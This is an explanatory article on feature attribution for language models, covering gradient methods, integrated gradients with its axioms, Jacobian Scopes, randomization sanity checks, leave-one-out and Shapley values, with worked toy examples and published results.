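# Feature attribution for language models: how gradient and ablation methods work, and how they are tested against known causes and human judgement

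## What an attribution claims, and the two ways it can be judged

Feature attribution is a way to explain a single output of a machine learning model by scoring how much each piece of the input contributed to it. For a language model, the pieces are usually words or fragments of words, and people tend to view the scores as a heat map, with stronger colour for higher scores. According to *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), researchers first developed gradient-based methods systematically for image classifiers and later adapted them to text. Engineers mostly use attributions to find out what led a model to a wrong answer, and auditors use them to check whether the model relied on something it should have ignored, such as a person's name.

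*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), a paper on a software library of attribution methods, gives the usual formal definition. A model is a function $f$ that turns a list of $d$ numbers into one number. An attribution method takes $f$ and a particular list, and returns a score for each of the $d$ numbers in the list. Many methods also need a baseline, a second input that represents the absence of information, to compare with the first. A language model does not fit this definition directly, because its input is text and its output at each step is a probability for every possible next token. The user therefore has to choose the input unit (the piece of text that receives a score) and the target (the single number that the scores explain) before running any method.

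### From text to numbers

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. It then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned during training and stored as a row in a table called the embedding matrix.

The embeddings go into a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it as a long series of additions. At every layer, attention blocks bring in information from other positions in the text, feedforward blocks transform what has arrived at each position, and both add their results to a running vector for that position. From the last vector the model computes a logit for every token in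 the vocabulary, an unbounded score that is higher for likelier tokens. The softmax function turns the logits $\ell_v$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u}}.$$

Classifiers work in much the same way but output fewer logits. A sentiment classifier, for example, might have one for "positive" and one for "negative". Many of the classifiers in the attribution literature build on BERT, an encoder-only model that reads a text in both directions at once. GPT-4 and other decoder-only models predict each token from the ones before it, as Palikhe, Wang and colleagues explain in *Towards Transparent AI* (2025). Most attribution methods require only that the whole transformer is a function from embeddings to logits and that this function has a gradient, so they can ignore the internals of either kind of model.

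A gradient measures how sensitive the target is to small changes in the token embeddings. If raising one number in a token's embedding very slightly raises the target by three times as much, the derivative with respect to that number is 3. The gradient is the collection of all these derivatives, and the software that trains neural networks can compute it in a single backward pass through the model. Each token has as many derivatives as its embedding has entries, so a method has to merge them into one score, for example by taking the length of the vector they form. A limitation is that the gradient describes tiny changes to an embedding, while text changes by whole tokens. No token has an embedding a hundredth of the way from "bad" to "good", and the model was not trained on one.

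Tokens are the natural input unit for gradients, but someone asking about a model's answer may care more about sentences, or about which of ten retrieved documents the answer came from. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also considers scores for pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans. When a model checks a claim against evidence, its answer may depend on the same name appearing in both, and a score for only one occurrence of the name cannot show that match.

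### Choosing the target

For a classifier, the obvious target is the logit or log-probability of the class in question. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each step of text generation as a classification over the vocabulary, with an input that grows by one token each time, so any attribution method made for classifiers can be applied. But a token competes with tens of thousands of alternatives, rather than the single alternative to a label like "positive", and the reasons for picking it get mixed together.

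Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, completing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". A standard gradient method tends to put the most weight on the word just before the prediction. This is reasonable, since "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than "walking". Yin and Neubig therefore attributed the difference between the score of "barking" and the score of an alternative. For the same model, sentence and prediction, the word that stands out is "dog" when the alternative is "crying" and "stop" when it is "walking".

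Even the scale on which one measures a single token matters. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, put 120 short factual questions to OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, and explained the tokens of its answers with the logit, the log-probability and the probability as targets in turn. The method was integrated gradients, which adds up gradients at many points between a baseline and the actual input. If the targets were interchangeable, they would rank the prompt tokens in the same order, which means a Spearman rank correlation of 1. The correlation was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. A little algebra explains why. With $\nabla$ for the gradient and $y$ for the chosen token,

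$$\nabla \log p(y) = \nabla \ell_y - \sum_v p(v)\,\nabla \ell_v, \qquad \nabla p(y) = p(y)\,\nabla \log p(y).$$

The logit scores one token alone, while the log-probability also falls when the logits of competing tokens rise. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by $p(y)$, so at any single point both gradients rank the input tokens in the same order. But $p(y)$ varies along the path from the baseline, so summing the two gradients along that path gives different attributions.

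Often the question is about a whole answer. The usual target is then the log-probability of the entire response, a sum over its tokens, each given the prompt $x$ and the response so far:

$$\log p(y_{1:T} \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses this sum, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same quantity to score each prompt token. The score is the logarithm of the response's probability with the token divided by its probability without it. If a response has probability 0.2 given the full prompt and 0.05 without the word "black", then "black" scores log 4, or about 1.4. The method scores the model's original response again under the altered prompt because, as Nguyen points out, letting the model write a new one would answer a different question.

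An attribution also depends on whether the model's own earlier words can receive credit. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", so a method that scores everything in the context is right to give them weight, but anyone who asks where "noir" came from wants to know about "black". In Nguyen's measurements, the model's own previous tokens received 29 per cent of the total attribution and the user's question only 25 per cent, with most of the rest going to the chat template's formatting tokens. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading such scores as evidence that the prompt hardly mattered. When Nguyen kept the earlier words in the context but did not let them receive scores, about half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens changed. An engineer tracing an invented fact in a summary might see that the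 model's own words received most of the attribution and adjust how it generates text, when scoring the source document alone would have pointed to a misleading passage.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

For a given input unit and target, an attribution is a claim that some parts of the input mattered more to this output than others. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two standards for judging it. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the way the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg criticized many papers in their field for conflating the two.

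Reviewers of the same film tend to agree, so a model trained on film reviews can learn to associate a certain title with praise and make little use of the rest of the text. Because of this risk, Andrew Maas and colleagues put different films in the training and test halves of Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, a collection of 50,000 labelled reviews they built in 2011. Their notes, hosted with the data on Hugging Face, explain that a model could therefore gain little by memorising words unique to a film. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) introduces ActorCorr, a version of these reviews in which the researchers deliberately created the same kind of fault with actors' names.

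Suppose a classifier that relies on titles in this way labels the review "The Lantern Room is a wonderful film" positive. Replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" doesn't change the label, but replacing the title with that of a film reviewers hated makes it negative. An attribution that gives "wonderful" the highest score is plausible, because any reader would have picked that word, but unfaithful, because the word didn't affect the output. Giving the title the highest score would be faithful but implausible. Someone judging by eye would choose the first attribution and miss the classifier's fault. The attribution alone doesn't show whether it is faithful, since the same scores would be faithful for a classifier that does respond to "wonderful".

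Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of explanations should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. They are equally wary of tests that ask whether explanations help users with a task. They imagine a system whose heat maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the maps that highlight content words and would make better decisions, even though no map reflected how the model decided. A good result in a user study therefore cannot replace evidence of faithfulness. Usefulness still has value, and Sun treats it as a separate quality, utility, alongside faithfulness and plausibility.

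Faithfulness is hard to test directly because, as Sun notes, nobody can observe a model's decision process and compare the explanation with it. Researchers instead use proxies, such as deleting the highest-scoring words to see whether the output changes, or they set up the cause themselves, as with the actors' names. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any method will be faithful in every case, because an explanation simplifies and so will always differ from what the model did on some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

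### Two small examples

Reading a heat map as an explanation also assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently of one another, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg state without endorsing. In language, this assumption regularly fails. Two small examples show how that affects the idea of a word's contribution. Example A is the phrase "not bad", with a sentiment score as the target. Example B is a review with two words of praise, say "brilliant" and "superb", either of which is enough on its own for the full score of 1.

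| Words present | Example A: "not", "bad" | Example B: "brilliant", "superb" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | −0.5 | 1 |
| Only the second | −2 | 1 |
| Both | +1 | 1 |

The numbers in the examples are made up, but the patterns appear in published work. In the human ratings from *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017), "never good" has a score of −0.542, "never easy" −0.112 and "never better" +0.666, so the effect of "never" depends heavily on the word that follows. Example B is a textual version of a tiny network in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which shows how gradients and single removals can both miss inputs that matter. When both of the network's inputs are on, turning off either one does not change the output.

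The right score for "bad" in Example A depends on the text it is added to. Adding "bad" to an empty text lowers the target by 2, but adding it to "not" raises the target by 1.5. The effect of "not" varies even more, from −0.5 on its own to +3 when "bad" is already there. In Example B, each word adds 1 to an otherwise empty review and 0 to a review that already contains the other word, although removing both lowers the target by 1.

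It helps to write the table as formulas. Let $n$ and $b$ equal 1 when "not" and "bad" are present and 0 when they are absent, and let $u$ and $w$ do the same for "brilliant" and "superb". Then

$$f_A = -0.5\,n - 2\,b + 3.5\,nb, \qquad f_B = u + w - uw.$$

In Example A, −0.5 belongs to "not" and −2 to "bad", but the 3.5 belongs to the pair, and the table doesn't determine how to divide it between them. The same is true of the −1 in Example B. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, address this by giving each interaction between a pair of features its own score. A method that gives only one score per word, and requires the scores to add up to the whole change in the target, has to assign the 3.5 to one of the words or split it between them. The formulas are also only one way to define the target's values between the four cases, where a word is in effect partly present.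 Gradients depend on these intermediate values, which removing whole words never uses.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) work through a simple interaction, the product $x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the baseline, integrated gradients gives each feature one half. With (1, 0) as the baseline, it gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. Both answers are correct, because the first divides up the effect of adding both features and the second measures what $x_2$ adds once $x_1$ is in place. A score can therefore be judged right or wrong only after the comparison is specified. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For "not bad", the comparison might be an empty text, the phrase with one word missing, or a rival phrase such as "very bad", in which case "not" should get all the credit because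 it is the only word that differs. Deleting "bad" from "not bad" lowers the target by 1.5, so a method meant to measure the effect of that deletion is wrong if it reports −2.

Researchers take four positions on attribution. Defenders of gradients hold that the model's own derivatives, summed along a path from a baseline where necessary, are the best guide to what it uses. Defenders of ablation prefer to remove parts of the input and measure what changes. Others trace information through the transformer from layer to layer, because they think a method for transformers should exploit how transformers work. Sceptics reject general-purpose scores and want every attribution to be used to answer a specific question stated in advance. These groups disagree partly about the evidence on four questions: whether removing high-scoring words and measuring the change in output is a valid test of faithfulness,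 whether the methods find causes that experimenters have planted in training data or prompts, whether the scores agree with the words that people mark as evidence, and whether seeing the scores helps people predict what a model will do.

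## The case for gradients: saliency and integrated gradients

Anyone who has a language model's weights can evaluate and differentiate the function it computes. Defenders of gradients think an attribution should follow from that function by a fixed rule. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, took this position because they found no experiment that could settle whether an attribution was right. If an attribution looks odd, the model may have relied on something odd, or the method may be at fault. Altering the highest-scoring pixels of an image doesn't show which is true, since the output may drop because the network wasn't trained on images like the altered one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan therefore listed properties that any attribution should have and looked for a rule that satisfied them.

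### From a gradient to one score per token

Write $x_i$ for the embedding of token $i$, $f$ for the target, and $g_i$ for the gradient of $f$ with respect to $x_i$. There are two common ways to reduce this gradient to one number:

$$S^{\text{norm}}_i = \lVert g_i \rVert, \qquad S^{\text{dot}}_i = g_i \cdot x_i = \sum_k g_{ik}\,x_{ik}.$$

The first is the gradient norm and the second is input times gradient. To compute the norm, Yin and Neubig add up the absolute values of the gradient's entries, while *Jacobian Scopes* takes the gradient's Euclidean length.

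The gradient norm and input times gradient measure different things. A small change $\delta$ to the embedding $x_i$ changes the target by about $g_i \cdot \delta$. Among all changes of length $\varepsilon$, the one along the gradient has the largest effect, about $\varepsilon\lVert g_i\rVert$. The L2 norm of the gradient therefore measures the largest effect, per unit length, that a small change could have. It has no sign, and the change with the largest effect may not move the embedding towards any word. Input times gradient estimates the effect of replacing the embedding with zeros. Here $\delta = -x_i$, so the target should fall by about $g_i \cdot x_i$. The estimate is positive for a token that supports the output and negative for one that counts against it, but it extrapolates the slope at $x_i$ all the way to zero.

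Suppose a token's embedding is (4, 3) and the gradient is (3, −4). The gradient's norm is 5, but its dot product with the embedding is 12 − 12 = 0. The target is sensitive to the embedding, yet shrinking the embedding slightly towards zero would leave the target unchanged. Authors also use the name "input times gradient" for different scores. *Jacobian Scopes* uses it for the length of the entry-by-entry product, here (12, −12), which is about 17, while Yin and Neubig use it for the dot product, which is 0.

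Gradients can change sharply between neighbouring points, which makes the scores noisy. SmoothGrad averages a score $S$ over $N$ copies of the input with random noise added:

$$S^{\text{smooth}}_i(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_i(x + \eta_j), \qquad \eta_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

### Integrated gradients and its axioms

All of these scores depend on the slope at or near the actual input, and the slope can be zero even where the input matters a lot. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although changing $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Researchers call this saturation. The zero score violates an axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity, which requires a nonzero score for a feature if the input and the baseline differ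 only in that feature and give different outputs.

Their other basic axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks that give the same output for every input receive the same attributions, even if they are built differently. Gradients satisfy it because a derivative depends only on the function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, among the methods that don't. DeepLIFT avoids saturation by passing finite differences back through the layers instead of gradients, but the chain rule doesn't hold for finite differences, so the result can depend on how the network breaks up the calculation.

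Integrated gradients combines the two properties by averaging slopes over the whole way from a baseline $x'$ to the input. All embeddings move together along a straight line, and

$$\mathrm{IG}_{ik} = (x_{ik} - x'_{ik}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ik}}\, d\alpha, \qquad S^{\text{IG}}_i = \sum_k \mathrm{IG}_{ik}.$$

The scores then satisfy completeness, which means that they add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. To prove it, let $h(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the target along the line. By the chain rule,

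$$h'(\alpha) = \sum_{i,k} (x_{ik} - x'_{ik})\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ik}}.$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $h(1) - h(0) = f(x) - f(x')$ on the left and the sum of all the scores on the right. Sensitivity follows because, if only one feature differs from the baseline, the factor in front of the integral is zero for every other feature, so the score of that one feature must equal $f(x) - f(x')$.

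Completeness alone is a weak requirement, since a rule that gave the whole difference to the first word of every text would meet it. Sundararajan and colleagues add that a variable with no effect on the function must score zero, and that the attribution for a weighted sum of two models must be the same weighted sum of their attributions, a property called linearity. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that linearity is useful when the outputs of several models are combined into one answer. The economist Eric Friedman had studied the same requirements in 2004 as rules for dividing the cost of a project among its users. Sundararajan and colleagues took from his work the theorem that only path methods, which integrate gradients along some route from baseline to input, meet all these requirements and implementation invariance. They then proved that the straight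 line is the only route that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values.

Integrated gradients is unique only among methods that use a single route. Shapley values, which average over many routes, also satisfy the axioms and can give different scores. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which returns the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values give each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective". The axioms also don't specify which baseline to use.

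### The two examples, worked

To take gradients for "not bad" and for the review with two words of praise, let the variables in the earlier formulas take any value between 0 and 1:

$$f_A = -0.5\,n - 2\,b + 3.5\,nb, \qquad f_B = u + w - uw.$$

The derivatives of $f_A$ are $-0.5 + 3.5b$ for "not" and $-2 + 3.5n$ for "bad". With both words present they equal 3 and 1.5. Integrated gradients starts from the empty text and moves along $n = b = \alpha$:

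$$\int_0^1 (-0.5 + 3.5\alpha)\,d\alpha = 1.25, \qquad \int_0^1 (-2 + 3.5\alpha)\,d\alpha = -0.25.$$

In Example B the derivatives are $1 - w$ and $1 - u$. Both are 0 at the actual input, but each averages 0.5 along the path.

| Method | "not" | "bad" | "brilliant" | "superb" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, from the empty text | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

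The gradient scores for "not bad" add up to 4.5, although the phrase scores only 1 more than the empty text. Each score equals the effect of deleting that word, because $f_A$ is linear in each variable separately. Integrated gradients splits the 3.5 that comes from the two words together equally between them, which still leaves "bad" slightly below zero. For the two words of praise, the gradient gives neither word any credit, while integrated gradients gives each word half.

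These formulas are only an illustration. Replacing $3.5\,nb$ with $3.5\,n^2b$ leaves the original table of four cases unchanged, but the gradient for "not" becomes 6.5 and integrated gradients gives about 1.83 and −0.83. So two models could respond identically to every deletion and still receive different attributions. A defender of gradients would say this is because the models are different functions, while a critic would say they differ only on inputs that no user can type.

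For a real network, a program replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{ik} \approx (x_{ik} - x'_{ik})\,\frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{j}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ik}}.$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the error within 5 per cent, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness provides a check. If the scores do not add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the user should add points. In Example A, where the correct sum is 1, this formula gives 1.175 with 20 points and about 1.012 with 300. Passing the check means the integral is accurate, but it is no evidence that the baseline or the path was a sensible choice.

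### Baselines and paths for text

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture as the baseline, which is a valid input but shows a person nothing. For text, they recommend setting every embedding to zero, reasoning that training tends to leave unimportant words with short embeddings. They acknowledge that no text corresponds to this input. They also advise choosing a baseline where the output is close to zero. This suits a classifier better than a language model, which gives some next tokens a higher probability than others whatever the input. Sarpong and Commey list other possible baselines, such as the average input, samples from the training data or a paraphrase of the sentence.

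The path is another difficulty, because the points between the baseline and the input don't correspond to actual words. *Jacobian Scopes* gives an example from Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B model, using a sentence in which the word "Columbia" seems to make the model call someone "liberal". Close to the zero baseline, the gradients were large and concentrated on the first few tokens. The paper attributes this to attention sinks, the tendency of transformers to direct much of their attention to the earliest tokens regardless of content. Further along the path, words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. In the total over the path, the early tokens outweighed "Columbia", which the gradient at the actual input had picked out. This is only one sentence, and "Columbia" is just the word a person would expect to matter. But the mechanism is a general concern, because integrated gradients gives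 the most weight to the part of the path with the steepest slopes, even if the model behaves strangely there.

Researchers have responded by changing the path. Sanyal and Ren's discretized integrated gradients (2021) replaces the straight line with points close to the embeddings of real words. Sequential integrated gradients moves one token at a time from the baseline to its embedding and leaves the rest of the sentence intact, so the model always receives something close to a full sentence. Completeness then applies to each token separately, so a token's total score equals the effect of replacing only that token with the baseline. One extra run of the model per token would produce the same totals without gradients. In Example A the totals are 3 and 1.5, and in Example B they are both 0. The sequential method no longer corrects for saturation, which was the reason to integrate.

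### Why this token and not that one

Yin and Neubig's contrastive explanations leave the rule alone and change the target. For "barking" against "walking", the gradient becomes

$$g^*_i = \nabla_{x_i}\big(\ell_{\text{barking}} - \ell_{\text{walking}}\big),$$

and the norm or the dot product turns it into a score as before. Evidence that raises both logits equally, such as the word "from", cancels out. So does the sum in the denominator of the softmax, which is the same for both tokens, so that $\log p(\text{barking}) - \log p(\text{walking})$ equals the difference in logits exactly. The choice between logit and log-probability, which changed the rankings so much in Nguyen's measurements, makes no difference to a contrastive score.

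To test the idea, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, only one of which is grammatical. In "Katherine can't help herself", the evidence for "herself" over "himself" is "Katherine". They wrote rules to find such evidence in 12 sets of sentence pairs, then scored each method by averaging 1 divided by the rank it gave the evidence, so a perfect score is 1. For GPT-2, the contrast raised the average for input times gradient from 0.58 to 0.64 and for the gradient norm from 0.57 to 0.60, while random scores averaged 0.58. For GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters, the two contrastive gradient methods averaged 0.59 and 0.61, and random scores averaged 0.59. These gains are small, and the test assumes that the model relies on the words that determine which sentence is grammatical. When GPT-2 preferred the ungrammatical word, the contrastive versions had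 no clear advantage.

The same idea works for whole responses. In *GRAINS*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) apply integrated gradients to the log-probability of a preferred response minus that of a dispreferred one. They sum over each token's embedding entries so that its score keeps its sign. They tested the scores on the chat models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with questions about truthfulness. Removing the tokens with the most negative scores substantially increased the models' preference for the preferred response, and removing those with the most positive scores reduced it. They used only five points along the path for these models, far fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues advise, but they only needed to find a few influential tokens for steering the model, which doesn't require exact scores.

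### Jacobian Scopes

*Jacobian Scopes* treats the choice of target more generally. Let $y$ be the vector from which the model computes its logits, $W$ the matrix that turns $y$ into logits, and $J_t$ the matrix of derivatives of $y$ with respect to the embedding of token $t$. The influence of token $t$ is

$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^{\top} J_t \rVert_2,$$

where the vector $v$ picks out the aspect of the output to explain. The paper offers three choices. In Semantic Scope, $v$ is the row of $W$ for one chosen token, which gives the gradient norm of that token's logit. In Fisher Scope, $v$ is the direction in which a small change to $y$ alters the predicted probabilities most, namely the leading eigenvector of

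$$F = W^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)W,$$

where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities. In Temperature Scope, $v$ is $y$ divided by its own length. Lengthening $y$ scales all the logits up together and makes the model more confident, so this version scores tokens by their influence on confidence. Each needs a single backward pass, which in one example on a workstation graphics card took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 for running the model forwards.

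The paper compares these scores with input times gradient and integrated gradients on six models. The two tasks were to predict the last word of a story passage (from the LAMBADA dataset) and the last word of an English translation from German. The test replaced the top-scoring 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell over 1,000 passages per task, with a larger fall counted as better.

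| Model | Stories: random / best older method / best Scope | Translation: random / best older method / best Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.26 / 1.28 / 1.32 | 0.30 / 1.04 / 1.09 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.23 / 1.12 / 1.17 | 0.19 / 0.77 / 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.35 / 1.72 / 1.86 | 0.25 / 1.36 / 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 / 1.39 / 1.55 | 0.20 / 1.12 / 1.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.42 / 1.56 / 1.67 | 0.41 / 1.36 / 1.39 |
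| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 / 1.70 / 1.81 | 0.18 / 1.34 / 1.20 |

The best Scope won by a statistically significant margin in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The other two were on translation, where integrated gradients won with the larger Gemma model and the result with the smaller Qwen model was inconclusive. All the gradient methods did far better than random choice, and the differences between them were mostly small. For example, on stories with the smaller Llama model, falls of 1.32 and 1.28 leave the correct word with about 27 and 28 per cent of its original probability. The comparison is also between the best of three new methods and the best of two old ones, chosen on the same passages. The best Scope varied from model to model.

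More surprisingly, Fisher and Temperature Scope did well without being given the correct word. The paper attributes this to the same tokens affecting both the whole distribution and the model's likely predictions. The results give little evidence that integration generally improves attribution. The plain gradient norm beat integrated gradients in 7 of the 12 settings, including all four with Llama models, but lost in all four with Qwen models. However, the paper took the length of each token's integrated vector instead of adding up its entries, so the scores have no sign and do not satisfy completeness.

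The results also depended on the choice of replacement. With a padding token instead of zeros, a Scope method was best or tied for best in all 12 settings, but the scores were closer together for the smaller Gemma model on stories. Every gradient method scored 0.80 or 0.81 there, and random choice scored 0.63. With zeros, Fisher Scope had scored 1.67 on the same model and random choice 0.42. How well such removal tests measure faithfulness, if at all, is a separate dispute.

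### Randomization tests

A simpler check is whether the scores depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) observed that an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using any model, produces images much like some published heat maps. In their first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the heat maps before and after. In their second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A method whose maps hardly change cannot help anyone debug the model.

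Plain gradients passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomization test on image classifiers. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass and produces crisp pictures, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were randomized. Integrated gradients and input times gradient had mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after many layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When pixels were ranked by signed score instead, the correlation with the original ranking dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

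*A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), an earlier workshop version of this work, defended integrated gradients with an experiment on handwritten digits. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in these images are black, and with a black baseline they score exactly zero for any network, which pushes the rank correlation towards 1. When Sundararajan and Taly left out those pixels but still ignored the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to about 0.4, the same as for the image multiplied by random numbers. The remaining similarity came from the factor $(x - x')$ in the formula, which makes the map resemble the image.

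Later work questioned whether the tests can rank methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that if a picture contains a single centred object, trained and untrained networks may both respond to it, so the method is not at fault for producing similar maps. When they put two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only one, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and untrained networks. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that uninformative random noise scores extremely well on the usual similarity measure. They also noted that when the lower layers ignore part of an image, randomizing the upper layers cannot make that part matter, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. The test can therefore flag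 methods for closer study, but passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness.

For text, the result depends heavily on how one reduces the gradient to a single score. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the first test on a BERT sentiment classifier. Integrated gradients passed, since randomizing just the top layer brought the typical similarity to the original scores close to zero. Embeddings have no visible outline that could appear in the map, and summing positive and negative entries cancels most of the contribution of the factor $(x - x')$.

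Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) reached a less favourable conclusion in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, using four BERT-like models and four datasets. They scored tokens by the norm, which drops the signs, and measured how far a trained classifier's top quarter of tokens overlapped with the top quarter after they randomized its final layers. They also measured the overlap between two classifiers trained from different starting points. For the gradient norm, the overlap averaged 69 per cent after randomization and 68 per cent between the two trained classifiers. The figures were 64 and 67 per cent for SmoothGrad, and 50 and 56 per cent for integrated gradients. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by removing tokens, separated the two cases clearly, with 29 and 65 per cent.

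Zafar and colleagues randomized only the layers on top of the language encoder, so Binder's objection applies. In the notation of *Jacobian Scopes*, new final layers change $v$ but not $J_t$, and a norm will still be large for tokens to which the encoder responds strongly. This is still a practical weakness, because norms alone may mostly reflect what the encoder responds to in any text rather than how this classifier uses it. Implementation invariance applies only to networks that agree on every possible input, and two trained classifiers that mostly predict the same labels can still be different functions with different gradients. The imperfect overlap between the two classifiers is therefore less of a problem for gradients than Zafar and colleagues suggest when they present it as a failure of that axiom.

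Like gradient methods, removal methods can be insensitive to the model they are meant to explain. *Double Trouble* (2021) examines a removal method that fills each gap with words suggested by a second language model. Randomizing the last layer of BERT classifiers changed this method's scores about 1.5 times less than it changed the scores from plain deletion. If the second model can easily guess a missing word from its context, it puts the same word back, and the word gets a low score even if the classifier relies on it heavily.

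## The case for measuring removals: leave-one-out, Shapley values and surrogate models

Defenders of ablation think a word's influence on an output is whatever changes when the word is removed, so they measure it by removing the word and running the model again. This compares two actual outputs, whereas a gradient describes the effect of input changes smaller than any edit to the text could make. Ablation also needs no access to the model's weights, so it works on models that companies offer only as an online service. But $n$ words can be present or absent in $2^n$ combinations, and the scores depend on which combinations one compares.

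Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, turned this idea into a general method for language. They erased single dimensions of word vectors, whole words and phrases, and units inside the network, and measured how each erasure changed the model's decision. If the decision got worse, the erased part had been important to it. If it got better, the erased part had been hurting the decision, so the method was also useful for analysing errors.

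### Leave-one-out

The simplest version removes one unit at a time and keeps the rest. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ units and $v(S)$ the target when the text contains only the units in $S$. Then

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

Leave-one-out gives the same scores as the plain gradient on both examples. In Example A, "not" scores 3 and "bad" scores 1.5. In Example B, "brilliant" and "superb" each score 0.

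The zeros are correct as measurements, because removing either word of praise leaves the other, which is enough on its own. But it would be wrong to conclude that neither word mattered. Similarly, when a search system gives a model several documents that state the same fact, each document can score zero even if the model took its answer from them.

### Shapley values

Shapley values deal with redundancy by measuring a unit's effect in many contexts. Imagine adding the units to an empty text one by one, in a random order. A unit's Shapley value is the average change in the target when it arrives:

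$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in $S$ come before $i$. With two words there are only two orders. "Bad" lowers the score by 2 if it comes first and raises it by 1.5 if it comes after "not", so its Shapley value is the average, −0.25. "Not" lowers the score by 0.5 if it comes first and raises it by 3 if it comes after "bad", so its Shapley value is 1.25. Each word of praise adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second.

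| Method | "not" | "bad" | "brilliant" | "superb" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

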